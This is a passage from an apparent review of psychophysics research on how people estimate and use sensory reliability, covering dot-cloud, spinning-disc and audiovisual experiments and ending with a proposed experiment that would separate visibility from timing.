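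Ernst and colleagues also had people follow a disc that really rocked, and subtracted their reaction time from the lag. They concluded that updating the weights takes less than a second. The rotation speed followed a regular cycle, so people might have learned to anticipate it, which would make the lag shorter than the estimation time. Viewers can also see the rotation speed directly, so the lag measures how quickly they respond to a visible sign of reliability rather than how quickly they could measure the noise itself.

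*Using the past to estimate sensory uncertainty*, by Beierholm, Rohe and colleagues (2020), tested whether people use past noise to judge a display's reliability even when they can judge it from the display alone. A cloud of 20 dots flashed every 200 milliseconds, with a horizontal standard deviation that varied over time between 2 and 18 degrees. Every 1.4 to 2.8 seconds the cloud moved to a new position and changed colour, and a sound played 5 degrees to its left or right. People reported where the sound came from and tried to ignore the dots. The more scattered the cloud seemed, the less it should have drawn their answers towards it.

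People gave a cloud of a given spread more weight when the spread was increasing than when it was decreasing, as if they still partly believed the earlier noise level. If they had used only the current cloud, they would have given it the same weight in both cases. In all four experiments, a model that used only the current cloud fitted clearly worse than a Bayesian model that learned from past clouds. A simple running average did about as well as the Bayesian model.

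The fitted average gave between 67% and 77% of the weight to the current cloud. Clouds from 4.1 to 5.4 seconds earlier counted for 5% as much as the current one, which corresponds to a memory window of 1.4 to 1.8 seconds. The fitted parameters match these times only if the model updates its estimate once per sound, or about every two seconds. Some information from the previous sound therefore survives, but the data can't show how quickly the estimate forms between sounds.

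In simulations, using earlier clouds as well reduced the average error of the noise estimate from 22% to about 14%. With clouds of five dots, the Bayesian model's error fell from 47% to 24%.

The researchers left out people whose answers didn't depend on the current spread at all. They excluded five of 30 people in the first experiment, five of 38 in the second, and two of 20 in the experiment with sudden jumps. So a few people may not have used the noise, even though they could see it in every cloud.

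### Noise inside the observer

Some noise arises in the senses, so it can't be detected in the stimulus itself. For example, a short burst of sound gives a listener one reading of its location. The listener could learn how unreliable such readings are only by comparing many of them with the true locations.

Hong and colleagues tested whether people know the size of this noise. Thirteen people located sounds and flashes, judged which came first, and decided whether they had a common source. Each sound and flash lasted 100 milliseconds, and the researchers never told people whether their answers were right. By fitting one model to all the tasks, the researchers could separate the actual noise from the noise level each person assumed.

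People typically underestimated the noise in their judgements of where sounds came from and of how far apart in time a sound and a flash were. This gives hearing too much influence. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 3 degrees for a sound and 1 degree for a flash, the sound should get 10% of the weight. If the listener believes the sound's noise has a standard deviation of only 2 degrees, the sound gets 20%.

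Lack of time to learn can't explain this mistake, because people have located sounds all their lives. Hong and colleagues point out that people estimated uncertainty accurately in studies of visual location and orientation, so the error may be specific to certain senses. If so, good weighting in one task is a poor guide to whether people know the noise in another.

### Relying on expectations when the evidence is poor

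An observer who knows how reliable the evidence is should rely on prior expectations most when the evidence is poor. The doctoral dissertation *Reliability estimation as a normative principle in dynamic models of decision making*, from the University of California, Irvine, applies this idea within a single decision. It describes an observer whose drift and bound both change as their belief about reliability develops.

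The dissertation then reports direct evidence that, as predicted, prior expectations bias choices most at the moments when the sensory evidence is most uncertain. This goes further than the earlier finding that a bias towards the more likely direction of motion grows with elapsed time, which an observer could produce by tracking time alone. In the experiment with varied tilts, by contrast, people relied less on a helpful cue when variability made their judgements worse. That cue concerned the whole trial, so the two results don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that people recognise some kinds of uncertainty better than others.

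### Does visibility at a glance explain the difference?

The experiments with changing reliability differ in several ways at once:

| Task | What shows the reliability | When it changes | What the data say about speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading from sight and balance | Coherence of many stars | At random between trials | Half a second would have been fast enough |
| Learned shapes | The identity of each shape | Every 250 ms | Affects neurons within 130 to 200 ms |
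| Spinning disc | Speed of rotation | Smoothly, in cycles of 5 to 15 seconds | Less than a second |
| Sound and cloud of dots | Spread of 20 dots | Gradually or in jumps | Mostly the current cloud, with a memory of 1.4 to 1.8 seconds |
| Butterfly net | Scatter of successive clouds | At random between trials | First effects after about half a second |
| Hidden source | Scatter of eight successive samples | Between blocks | Within a block |
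| Volatile dot motion | Fluctuations between video frames | At random between trials | No clear sign that subjects used it |

The first four rows fit the proposed explanation fairly well. In each case, a visible feature of the display indicates reliability, and observers respond to it within a trial or a few seconds. The volatile dots fit too, because their extra noise appeared only as fluctuation over time.

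Inferring noise from changes over time needn't be slow. In the butterfly net task, people could not judge the scatter from a single cloud, yet they began to respond soon after the second one.

The explanation also fails in the other direction. People could see in one glance that the eight striped patches had varied tilts, and often reported this correctly, but they didn't become more cautious. Visible variability seems to help only if people understand that it makes their judgement less accurate. This is easy to see with a cloud of dots, because the scatter hides the centre they are trying to find. Even the dot clouds only partly support the explanation, since people kept relying on earlier clouds when the current one already showed its spread.

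Two other differences may matter as much as visibility. In the butterfly task, each position stayed on the screen for a quarter of a second, long enough for people to see it separately, while the volatile motion changed with every video frame. People in the butterfly task also had to report their uncertainty and were rewarded for reporting it accurately, whereas monkey D lost almost nothing by ignoring the volatility.

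An experiment could separate these factors by showing people the same 20 dots either all at once or one after another, and asking whether the dots' average position is to the left or right. The scatter would vary randomly between trials, and a cue favouring one side would give people a reason to notice the scatter. If people relied more on the cue when the dots were more scattered, but only when they saw all the dots at once, the difficulty would lie in comparing readings over time. If they did so equally in both cases, the volatile dots probably failed to affect behaviour because they changed too fast or the subjects had too little to gain. Speeding up the sequence or reducing the value of the cue would then show which.
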